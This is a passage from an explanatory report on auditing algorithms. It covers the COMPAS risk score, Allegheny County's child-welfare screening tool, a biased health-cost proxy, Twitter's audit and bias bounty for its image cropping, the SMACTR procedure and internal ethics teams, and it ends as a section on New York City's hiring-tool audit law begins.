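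An auditor could instead compare the share of each group that a tool flags, as New York City's hiring audits do with the impact ratio, but Chouldechova considers equal shares difficult to justify for predictions of crime. Results for small groups need care under any measure. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold can flag noise in small subgroups, and recommends statistical tests instead.

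### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides judged COMPAS by new arrests, a proxy for new crimes. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, point out that most tests for bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, despite longstanding doubts that they are. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

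Missing crimes matter more when the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 of every 100 flagged people have a new arrest, but the police catch 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 75% in the second. If every arrest is justified, about 67 of every 100 flagged people in the first group reoffended, compared with 80 in the second. Measured by new arrests, the score looks equally accurate for both groups, but it overstates the risk of the more heavily policed group relative to the other.

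This objection undermines the vendor's defence, but it also affects ProPublica's error rates. Some of the "false positives" committed new crimes but were never caught. There may be more of them in one group than the other, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one ProPublica measured. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to quantify the problem by estimating how much offending goes unobserved, though any such correction depends on the quality of the estimate.

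Auditors can also look at violent crime alone, for which arrest records are more complete. ProPublica did this with COMPAS's separate violence score and found a similar pattern. The false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the predictive values were 21% and 17%. About four in five people flagged for violence had no new arrest for a violent crime, so the score was a poor guide to violence in either group.

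### COMPAS and similar tools in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS remained in use after the audit, but the audit had some influence in Wisconsin. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the Loomis ruling there cited the audit and required warnings to accompany the scores. A judge who reads the warning may be more cautious, but still has to decide how far to discount a particular score.

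Severson (2026) reports in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* that Northpointe is now called equivant and that hundreds of US jurisdictions use COMPAS. This draft study for a New Mexico jail examined 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024. The jail uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security, so Severson tested whether it predicted misconduct in custody rather than new arrests after release. Staff recorded misconduct in 9.9% of minimum-security bookings, 16.6% of medium and 26.6% of maximum.

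Much of that difference reflects length of stay. Maximum-security stays averaged 63 days and minimum-security stays 22, and people who stay longer have more opportunity to break rules. Per 1,000 people held for 30 days, there were 235 infractions at minimum security, 240 at medium and 276 at maximum. Given one random booking with misconduct and one without, the tool ranks them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Severson notes that grouping the scores into three levels probably lowers this figure, and Severson supports continued use of COMPAS alongside other information.

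A decade after ProPublica's audit, the study compared results by age and sex but not by race, so it leaves the central question of the COMPAS dispute unexamined for this jail. The weights in the formula are also still secret.

Other states are checking rival tools. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* drew on 131,899 assessments and found weak-to-moderate predictive performance. *Risk Assessments in Nebraska's Criminal Justice Agencies* (Welch, 2025), a study required by a 2024 state law, covers the tools that prisons, parole and probation use.

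A more basic problem is that a formula cannot give a reliable score if staff enter the wrong information. Colorado's corrections department told legislators that an audit of a random sample had found error rates of up to 98% in some parole risk assessments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1315* (2026). The legislature ordered the department to set up a team to review completed assessments, with regular reviews in place by the end of August 2026.

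Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026, using technology from the non-profit Recidiviz. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that their announcement did not explain how they calculated the figure. The improvement could mean that the system wrongly flags fewer peaceful prisoners, or that it misses fewer violent ones.

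## Allegheny County's child-welfare score and its effects

ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores with later arrests, but it could not tell what judges would have decided without the scores. Researchers have tried to answer that kind of question about a score used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which families to investigate.

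### How the tool works

State law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. About four in five reports concern other risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. The tool scores only these reports.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes its child-welfare score in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. They used about 800 pieces of information that the county already held when each call came in. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the data cover everyone named in a report and include past contact with child welfare, public benefits,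 criminal records and mental-health care.

The first version predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether the child would be placed outside the home. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a family can be reported repeatedly without any serious abuse or neglect. Newer versions predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

The software turns these probabilities into a score from 1 to 20, where each step stands for a twentieth of the range from lowest to highest risk. In the original version, the call screener saw the highest score of any child in the household. By 2024, the county had replaced some of the numbers with labels:

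| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | The score itself | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. Neither the investigator who then visits the family nor any later caseworker ever sees the score, so it can affect who gets a visit but cannot directly influence what the investigator concludes.

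### The Stanford evaluation

After a competition for the contract, the county commissioned Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects, although it calls the evaluation independent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when the county scored a report only if it already had a record of one of the children.

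They needed a definition of a correct decision. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The results, in per cent and before any statistical adjustment, were:

| Measure | Before | After |
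|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 39.3 | 46.4 |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 47.3 | 47.5 |
| Accurate decisions not to investigate | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Share of reported children investigated | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Share of white children investigated | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| Share of Black children investigated | 53.1 | 50.3 |

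Decisions to investigate became somewhat more accurate, while the accuracy of decisions not to investigate hardly changed. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of children, the evaluators estimated that about 24 more children a month were correctly investigated, almost all of them white.

The definition favours the tool in one respect, because the evaluators counted new reports as evidence that an investigation had been right, and the tool's first version predicted new reports. A tool that only picked out families whom neighbours and schools often report would do well on this measure. The county stopped predicting new reports because they need not reflect serious harm, and that objection applies equally to using them to evaluate the tool.

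**Trends.** Comparing two averages can mislead if the numbers were already rising or falling. The evaluators therefore also ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the months before a change and another to the months after. In simplified form:

share = a + b × month + c × after + d × after × months since launch

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, so *c* is the jump at the launch and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. (The full model has similar terms for a change in state law at the end of 2014.) For the accuracy of investigations, the jump was 10.2 percentage points, much larger than the 3.8-point difference between the averages, because accuracy was declining in both periods, by about 0.19 points a month before the launch and 0.47 after it. If both trends had continued, the benefit would have disappeared after about three years (10.2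 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 36 months). But the change in trend was not statistically significant, so it suggests only that the early gain might not last.

The two methods give different results for workload. The average share of children investigated fell by two points after the tool's launch. But the share had already been falling and largely stopped falling after the launch, so the county may have investigated more families than it would have without the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) concludes that the tool did not increase the rate of investigation, but the trends do not justify that conclusion.

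**Consistency.** The evaluators also tested whether the shared score made different screeners' decisions more alike. They found no significant change among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 reports in each period, but with so few people, they would probably have detected only a large effect.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

The county made two other changes when it introduced the tool. Staff previously had to visit any household with a child under seven before closing a report, and the county lowered that age to four. It also gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions to their supervisors. Although an interrupted time series can distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, it cannot separate the tool's effect from those of other sudden changes made at the same time. The evaluators suspected, for instance, that the new age limit explained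 why decisions not to investigate had become slightly less accurate for children aged four to six.

Randomly assigning reports to screeners with and without the score would have dealt with this problem, but the county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) studied a later version of the tool and added a comparison group, the abuse reports that the county must investigate regardless of the score. If outcomes changed just as much for those children, something other than the tool was probably responsible. The share of investigated children whom the county removed from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points for the reports that the tool scores and by 1.5 points for the abuse reports. The difference would suggest that the tool reduced removals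 by 1.2 points. In relative terms, however, both shares fell by a third, which would suggest that the tool had no effect, and the data don't establish which comparison is right.

Other results were more favourable. When screeners chose not to investigate, the chance that a new report would lead to services within 180 days fell from roughly 6.6% to 3.9% between the two periods studied, so the county did not seem to be overlooking more families in need. The evaluators concluded that the tool and related policies had together brought modest improvements. But they warned that the periods were about three years apart and that the second included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, whose effects they could not fully remove.

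### Did it reduce racial disparities?

In its 2019 summary, the county credited the tool with reducing the gap between the rates at which it opened cases for Black and white children. In its 2024 review, it said that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The Stanford evaluators were more cautious, reporting in 2019 that the tool's effects showed no large or consistent differences between racial groups, and in 2023 that some gaps had narrowed modestly.

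The strongest figures in the county's review come from a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. The last two helped develop the tool, so the study is not fully independent. The three researchers compared the change in the Black–white gap among scored reports with the change among reports that the tool did not affect. They estimated that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and that the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the two gaps would have moved in parallel without the tool.

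De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the first 17 months of use and found only a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children. They concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced disparities nor made them worse. All these studies rely on the same county's records, so they corroborate one another less than studies of different places would. The county also cites a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, in which the racial gap in investigations halved. The trial is stronger evidence that such tools can narrow the gap, but its result may not hold in Pittsburgh.

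The racial gap narrowed in the first evaluation, and much of the change came from white children, whose families became more likely to have a case opened after an investigation. Whether this is fairer depends on the true rate of neglect in each group, which, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince pointed out, nobody knows. The change is an improvement if the county had been overlooking neglected white children, but otherwise more white families now have cases they did not need.

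### How call screeners override the score

*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, reports that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and that call screeners reduced the bias by overriding the score. This finding and the county's can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. The county compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool on its own. A score that is more biased than the people using it could still help them if they follow it mostly where it is right.

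A software fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to test whether screeners do this. For a time after the launch, the system wrongly recorded some inputs as zero, so some displayed scores were wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared both these and the displayed scores with screeners' decisions after the launch. For reports from before the launch, they could calculate only the correct score.

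Screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. At the time, it labelled reports with a placement score of 18 or more "mandatory", although a supervisor could still agree not to investigate. Of the reports that deserved this label, the county investigated 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards. When the label was displayed, staff followed it only 66% of the time, and 57% when it was a mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' conclusions supported these choices, since more than half of the underscored families they visited received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

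This is good evidence that screeners can catch a faulty calculation but weaker evidence that they can catch a faulty model, because the study defined the "correct" score as the one the tool would have given with the right inputs. The screeners could also look up the original records, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether screeners hired later would do as well.

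Interviews suggest that screeners do not always find it easy to override the tool. The county's review summarises research by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different inputs to find out. Some felt under pressure to agree with it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. If that is typical, a tool's average effect will be small even when its predictions are good.

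### The 2023 audit and the county's reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit group of statisticians, audited the tool without a contract from the county. The ACLU had asked the county for data and documents two years earlier, as it explains in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*. The auditors examined the tool's design, whereas the Stanford evaluators had measured average outcomes. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats the developers' technical choices as policy decisions.

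The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, lists three of their objections: risk by association, the collection of too much data, and the lack of any way to amend old records.

Each household receives the highest score of any child in it, which partly explains risk by association. If each step on the scale holds 5% of all scores, the top three steps should hold 15%, but 22.6% of the children in Stanford's pre-launch data belonged to households in the "mandatory" category. The population may have changed since the developers set the scale, but using the highest score would also raise the share, especially for large families.

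The other two objections concern predictors based on a parent's past. Mental-health records can reveal a disability, and a parent cannot undo an old diagnosis or time in jail. HRDAG (2023) quotes the auditors as writing that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and "offer no means of recourse".

These objections concern how the tool treats particular families, so higher average accuracy does not refute them. They also do not show how many families the county investigated wrongly, because that would require knowing what was happening in each home.

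The county does not mention the audit in its 2024 review, but it responds to similar criticism. It stresses that people make every decision and that the realistic alternative is an unaided screener or a paper checklist, either of which can be worse. In a California study by the tool's developers and others, 74.9% of the children whom a similar model placed in its top risk group later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group selected by the state's standard checklist. The county also commissioned an ethics review, and its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) endorses the reviewers' view that a county with a more accurate way to predict risk would need a good ethical reason not to use it.

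The tool is still in use. The county has also advised other places that are considering one.

### Removal from home is not the same as harm

The ethics reviewers' argument depends on what the tool accurately predicts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but its 2024 review describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal. Removal is a proxy target, a measurable outcome that the model predicts in place of the outcome that matters.

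Court-ordered removal has advantages as the outcome to predict. Courts record every removal, whereas no complete record of harm to children exists. A removal order is also more serious than another call to the hotline, and the people who decide on one have not seen the score. But removal depends on who reports a family and on what investigators and judges decide, as well as on what happens to the child. The data therefore count a harmed child as safe if nobody notices the harm, and count a child as having been in danger if a court removes the child without good reason.

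Using court removals to measure danger to children can mislead an auditor. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 reported children, of whom 100 are in danger. In the first group, courts remove 60 of the endangered children and, by mistake, 20 others. In the second, they remove 40 endangered children and 5 others. A model that predicted removals perfectly would put the average risk at 8% in the first group and 4.5% in the second, although the danger is the same. An auditor who compared the scores with removals would find no error. Tests of COMPAS that use arrests to measure reoffending have the same problem.

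*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) notes that a decision to investigate can change the likelihood of the event the model predicts. If a visit leads to help that keeps a family together, the county's records show that the child was never removed. A model trained on such records may score similar families as low-risk, and staff may then leave them without help.

Evaluators can measure harm more directly by using records that the agency does not create, such as hospital records. In the Larimer County trial, the gap in hospital stays for injuries between Black and white children fell by 56%. Allegheny County's 2024 review still listed the tool's effect on child safety as something to evaluate in future, more than seven years after the tool's launch.

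### A health-care score that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems used a commercial score based on a bad proxy to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A 2019 study in *Science*, recounted in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

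Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because the score predicted costs as designed. The researchers, led by the physician Ziad Obermeyer, needed a separate measure of illness. They used records from a large academic hospital, which contained patients' scores, costs and diagnoses. Because the hospital was a customer that used the score, the researchers did not depend on the vendor for access. When they contacted the vendor, it repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

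### Should an audit question the system's purpose?

Ragnedda and Ruiu use this case to argue that auditors start too late. If an institution has already chosen what to predict, an auditor may certify an unequal policy because the software carries it out consistently. They want auditors of every consequential system to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Auditors would also have to name each proxy and explain why it represents the real goal.

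The health-care score suits this argument unusually well. Anyone who asked why it predicted cost could have found a better target in the same hospital records, and the vendor could adopt that target while still aiming to find patients who needed help. Allegheny County has no comparable records of harm. An auditor could still ask the county to state consistently what the score predicts, and compare high and low scores with injuries. Both tasks are factual and seem a reasonable part of any audit.

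Whether the county should rank families by risk at all is harder to audit. Stapleton and colleagues put the question to 35 people in seven discussion groups, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Some said the county would do better to give the money to families. The county's review states that the groups' concerns do not appear justified, and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to a complaint about bias but not to the one about money. An auditor has no agreed standard for settling the dispute over money, and no mandate from voters to do so. The most an auditor can properly do is report who chose the goal and which alternatives they rejected, and leave the judgement to people who are accountable for it.

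In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about three public systems, including the Allegheny tool. They argue that agencies record public participation in forms such as attendance counts and coded feedback, which leave no place for a demand not to use the system at all. In Allegheny, they trace the problem to procurement and design, before community engagement began. Because they relied on a close reading of official texts, they cannot show whether objections influenced officials in ways that nobody wrote down. The county lists community engagement among the steps it took before the launch, so an auditor who asked only whether consultation had happened would have to answer yes. An auditor would learn more by asking whether anyone consulted had the power to stop the project, and what they changed.

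## Twitter's audit of its own image cropping

A company that audits its own product can both publish its findings and change the product, whereas the auditors of COMPAS and the Allegheny tool could only publish findings. Twitter, now called X, did both in 2021, when employees tested whether the software that cropped users' photographs treated people of different races and genders equally.

### How the software chose a crop

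Twitter cropped photographs so that previews had a consistent size and more posts fitted on a screen. It originally centred each crop on the most prominent face. In 2018, Twitter explained that its face detector often missed faces or found them where there were none. It replaced the detector with a model that predicted *saliency*, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Engineers trained the model on eye-tracking data, which record where people's eyes rest.

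*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software cropped a photograph. It laid a grid over the photograph and gave each point a saliency score. It then trimmed either the width or the height, keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. If the scores on the left and right were almost symmetrical, it cropped to the centre instead. When two people stood too far apart to fit in one frame, the preview usually showed the person with the highest-scoring point.

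### The complaints and the earlier test

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted that Twitter's previews favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Users began testing other pictures, including one of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, for which the preview showed McConnell (WHYY, *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*). Other users complained of crops that centred on women's bodies instead of their faces.

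A few striking examples cannot establish a pattern. When one user ran 92 trials with photographs on a plain white background, the software favoured Black faces.

Twitter had tested the model before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that testers put two faces in one image, recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, and did this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. The company called its failure to publish the method an oversight.

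The test was also small, with only 200 trials. Even if a model has no preference, chance can easily move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07). The test could therefore have missed a preference for white faces as large as the one Twitter later reported.

### What the company's team found

Most of the auditors came from Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta). They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a randomly chosen photograph from one group beside one from the other, recorded which the software favoured, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the software treated both groups alike, it would favour each in 50% of pairs, a standard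 called demographic parity.

| Groups compared | Group favoured | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The first four results appear in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), and the last in the team's paper. Some users had reported that the algorithm favored men, but the audit found that it favored women. The margin of error was about one percentage point, so even 52% was unlikely to be due to chance in how the images were paired. However, that margin applies only to this collection, whose 213 white women appeared repeatedly in the pairings.

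The preference also depended on how the team combined the pictures. When they scored each photograph separately and compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the difference arose because lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the collection, but they had not proved this. They stressed that this explanation, even if true, would not excuse the disparity.

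Yee and colleagues also found that the cropping rule could magnify small differences. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, a rule that picks the higher score shows the first face every time. They called this "argmax bias". The bias matters on a social network because everyone who shares a popular photograph gets the same crop.

### What outsiders found with the same code

Twitter published its code, which let outsiders check its work. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found a much larger disparity between white and Black women, with the software choosing the white woman in 409 of 500 pairs, or 82%. They used standardised portraits, stacked in a very tall image like the one of Obama and McConnell. They warned that a small change to the shape, lighting or background could transform the results, so a tester could easily produce whichever answer suited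 them. Neither Twitter's 57% nor this 82% is a general measure of the software's bias, and a company's figure deserves little trust unless others can vary the test.

The two audits also differed on whether crops focused on women's bodies. Twitter's team examined 100 photographs of each gender and found about three per group in which the crop centred on something other than the head, typically the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues examined 336 red-carpet photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops and found that the crop emphasised the body in 138 (41%). Both teams thought the software was selecting text and logos rather than bodies as such.

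Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose pictures like those in the complaints. This makes their test the better check on the complaints, but it also means the 41% is not an estimate for all photographs of women. On the same pictures, Google's cropping tool cut into the face in only three cases and Apple's model produced no body-focused crops, so the fault was avoidable.

### The argument about choice

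Yee and colleagues argued that a 50% result in every comparison would not have solved the problem. Their main concern was representational harm, in which depictions reinforce a group's subordinate position. Cropping a darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers means something different from cropping one out of a picture of two criminals, and the software could not distinguish these cases. Demographic parity also assumes that each photograph has a best crop that eye-tracking can reveal, but the person who posted it may have wanted to show something else and could not choose the crop.

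The team compared six designs, including one in which users choose the point to crop around. That design gives them full control but adds a step to every post. Leaving photographs uncropped avoids the extra step, but very long or wide ones shrink until they are hard to read. The team preferred to show the whole picture wherever possible.

The argument is persuasive here because Twitter could drop the automated decision without losing much. A child-welfare hotline that did the same would still need someone to decide which families to visit.

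Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and introduced them for standard-shaped photographs on its mobile apps by May. Gizmodo (2022) attributes the change to the team's findings, but the public complaints probably mattered more. Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, months before it had those findings. The audit strengthened the case for removing the crop instead of adjusting the model.

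### The bias bounty and the end of the team

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find harms in an algorithm, much as software companies pay hackers to report security flaws. Twitter (2021) called its bias bounty contest the industry's first. For a week in the summer of 2021, anyone could examine the cropping model and compete for prizes of $500 to $3,500.

According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), META's director, Rumman Chowdhury, first needed the chief technology officer's approval for the contest. The team then had about four weeks to organise it and clear it with the company's legal, security and marketing departments. About 32 entries arrived, and the staff had less than 48 hours to grade them.

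The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it rarely chose people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it preferred English to Arabic text in memes and lighter-skinned emojis to darker ones. One entrant showed that users could avoid the crop by adding a border to their picture. META's figures had covered only two racial groups and two genders, so the contest quickly exposed problems the small team had not examined. Twitter said in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that it would use the contest's scoring system in its internal risk assessments.

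That scoring system gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League told Tech Brew that this would discourage work on small groups, such as trans people, who can suffer the worst harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant, that users could already test it by posting pictures, and that the prizes totaled only $7,000. Twitter had already stopped using the algorithm for most mobile photographs, so bad results could do little damage to the product. The bounty opened the internal audit to more people but did not make it independent, because Twitter chose the target, the rules and the judges, one of whom was its own head of security.

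Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company dismissed all but one member of META, and the last left that month, according to Syme in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*. The staff had expected the dismissals and rushed to publish several papers beforehand. The Quint reports that, according to Chowdhury, the company had shelved the team's work, including research on political bias, until the sale.

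### SMACTR, a procedure for internal audits

In January 2020, Raji and colleagues, from Google and the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed SMACTR, a five-stage procedure for auditing a product before launch. The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. One of their examples is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

| Stage | What auditors do | Main documents | Photo booth example |
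|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for, whom it may affect and which principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment | The main risk is excluding or annoying customers |
| Mapping | Identify and interview those involved, and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview report, failure analysis | The booth may ignore people who smile differently, such as some autistic people |
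| Artifact collection | Gather records about the data and model | Checklist, model card, datasheet | Most faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | The detector works less well for some groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Retrain on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional |

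A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet explains where a dataset came from. The design history file, an idea from medical devices, contains the records needed to reconstruct key decisions. Raji and colleagues also imagine a second case, a child-abuse screening tool, and conclude that the company might have to halt or cancel the project.

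Twitter launched its cropping model two years before SMACTR existed, so it could not have followed the procedure. Its later audit matches some SMACTR stages better than others. The 2021 paper covers much of what scoping requires, including the system's purpose and its possible harms, but its questions came from complaints users had already made. Twitter admitted in 2020 that it should have thought about these harms when it designed the product.

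The audit fits the mapping stage least well. One of the three auditors worked on Twitter's models, but the paper has no stakeholder map or interviews with the people who approved the launch, so it cannot explain why 200 trials had seemed enough. It recommends research with users from marginalised groups but includes none.

For artifact collection, the team released code and named three public eye-tracking datasets. Prabhu and colleagues noticed that Twitter's 2018 announcement had also mentioned "some third-party saliency data". These may be the same datasets, and a datasheet would have shown whether they were. The team did not test whether the eye-tracking data were a source of bias, although Twitter concluded after the contest that they often were.

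Twitter's audit best fits SMACTR's testing stage, and the bounty added deliberate attempts to provoke failures, which SMACTR recommends. But the audit had no chart ranking the risks. For the reflection stage, the comparison of six designs served as a mitigation plan, and the company changed the product. Twitter went further than SMACTR by publishing its method, results and code, because SMACTR's auditors report mainly to people inside the company.

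### Are company audit teams worth having?

The usual argument for internal audits is early access, and Twitter's experience only partly supports it. Staff tested the model before launch, but the test was weak, and outsiders could not point this out because they had not seen the method. Access to design documents is also of limited use when the documents were never written, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

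The stronger argument for internal audits is that employees can get a product changed. META could recommend removing the crop to the managers who controlled it, and could persuade executives to let outsiders look for flaws in the model. But those executives could also have refused or kept the results private. In Tech Brew's *Algorithms Are Everywhere. How Are We Fighting Their Bias?*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warns that internal auditors may have incentives to let a flawed system proceed. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

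Management pressure can be direct. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes a leaked recording in which Microsoft executives told ethics staff that company leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in products as quickly as possible. Microsoft later closed that team. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, and Amazon's streaming service Twitch laid off its ethical AI unit. Google disputed a report that it had made similar cuts.

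Microsoft and Meta replied that they had moved such work into product teams. Staff there may hear about problems sooner, but they are less independent of the engineers whose work they would have to audit. These cuts show how easily a company can end audits that no law requires. They don't show that the teams' findings were wrong or unwelcome, since the companies were laying off many other employees too. Publication offers some protection, since Musk's Twitter could not withdraw the findings about cropping from public view after dismissing the auditors.

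### Company audits in 2025 and 2026

Professional internal auditors now also check AI systems. *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust* (Brown, 2026) reports a talk that Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, gave to accountants in autumn 2025. Anburaj distinguished three kinds of audit. A governance audit checks whether a company has suitable policies, approvals and oversight, so a company could pass one while using a seriously biased model. A model audit examines the data and whether the model works as intended. A functionality audit compares the model's outputs with its purpose and looks for unexpected effects.

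Anburaj also described several obstacles: companies have no common framework and are writing their own, the technology keeps changing, and colleagues may resist. Many companies use models from outside suppliers, so their auditors need contracts that allow them to inspect those models. Without one, an internal auditor may have only black-box access and lose the main advantage over outsiders. The talk shows how one practitioner approaches the work, but it includes no results from Meta's audits, so readers cannot judge whether the audits led to changes.

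Inside access still matters at X, even though the company has published much of the code that selects and ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which runs to about 615,000 lines, by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to its source. They found 13 places where working code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For instance, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75 by default, but X can change that number without changing the public code. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's addition of its language model, Grok, made inspection harder.

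An X employee with the right permissions could look up that multiplier, while an outsider can only estimate its effect. The public benefits from the employee's access only if the company allows the audit and discloses the result. Law can reduce this dependence on the company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act, as Verma and colleagues explain, requires risk management, technical documentation and system logs. These would give outside inspectors something to examine even if a company dismissed its own auditors. Raji and colleagues make a similar point about aviation and medicines, where internal audits help control risk but are only part of a wider system of checks.

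## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded, describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

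### Which tools the law covers

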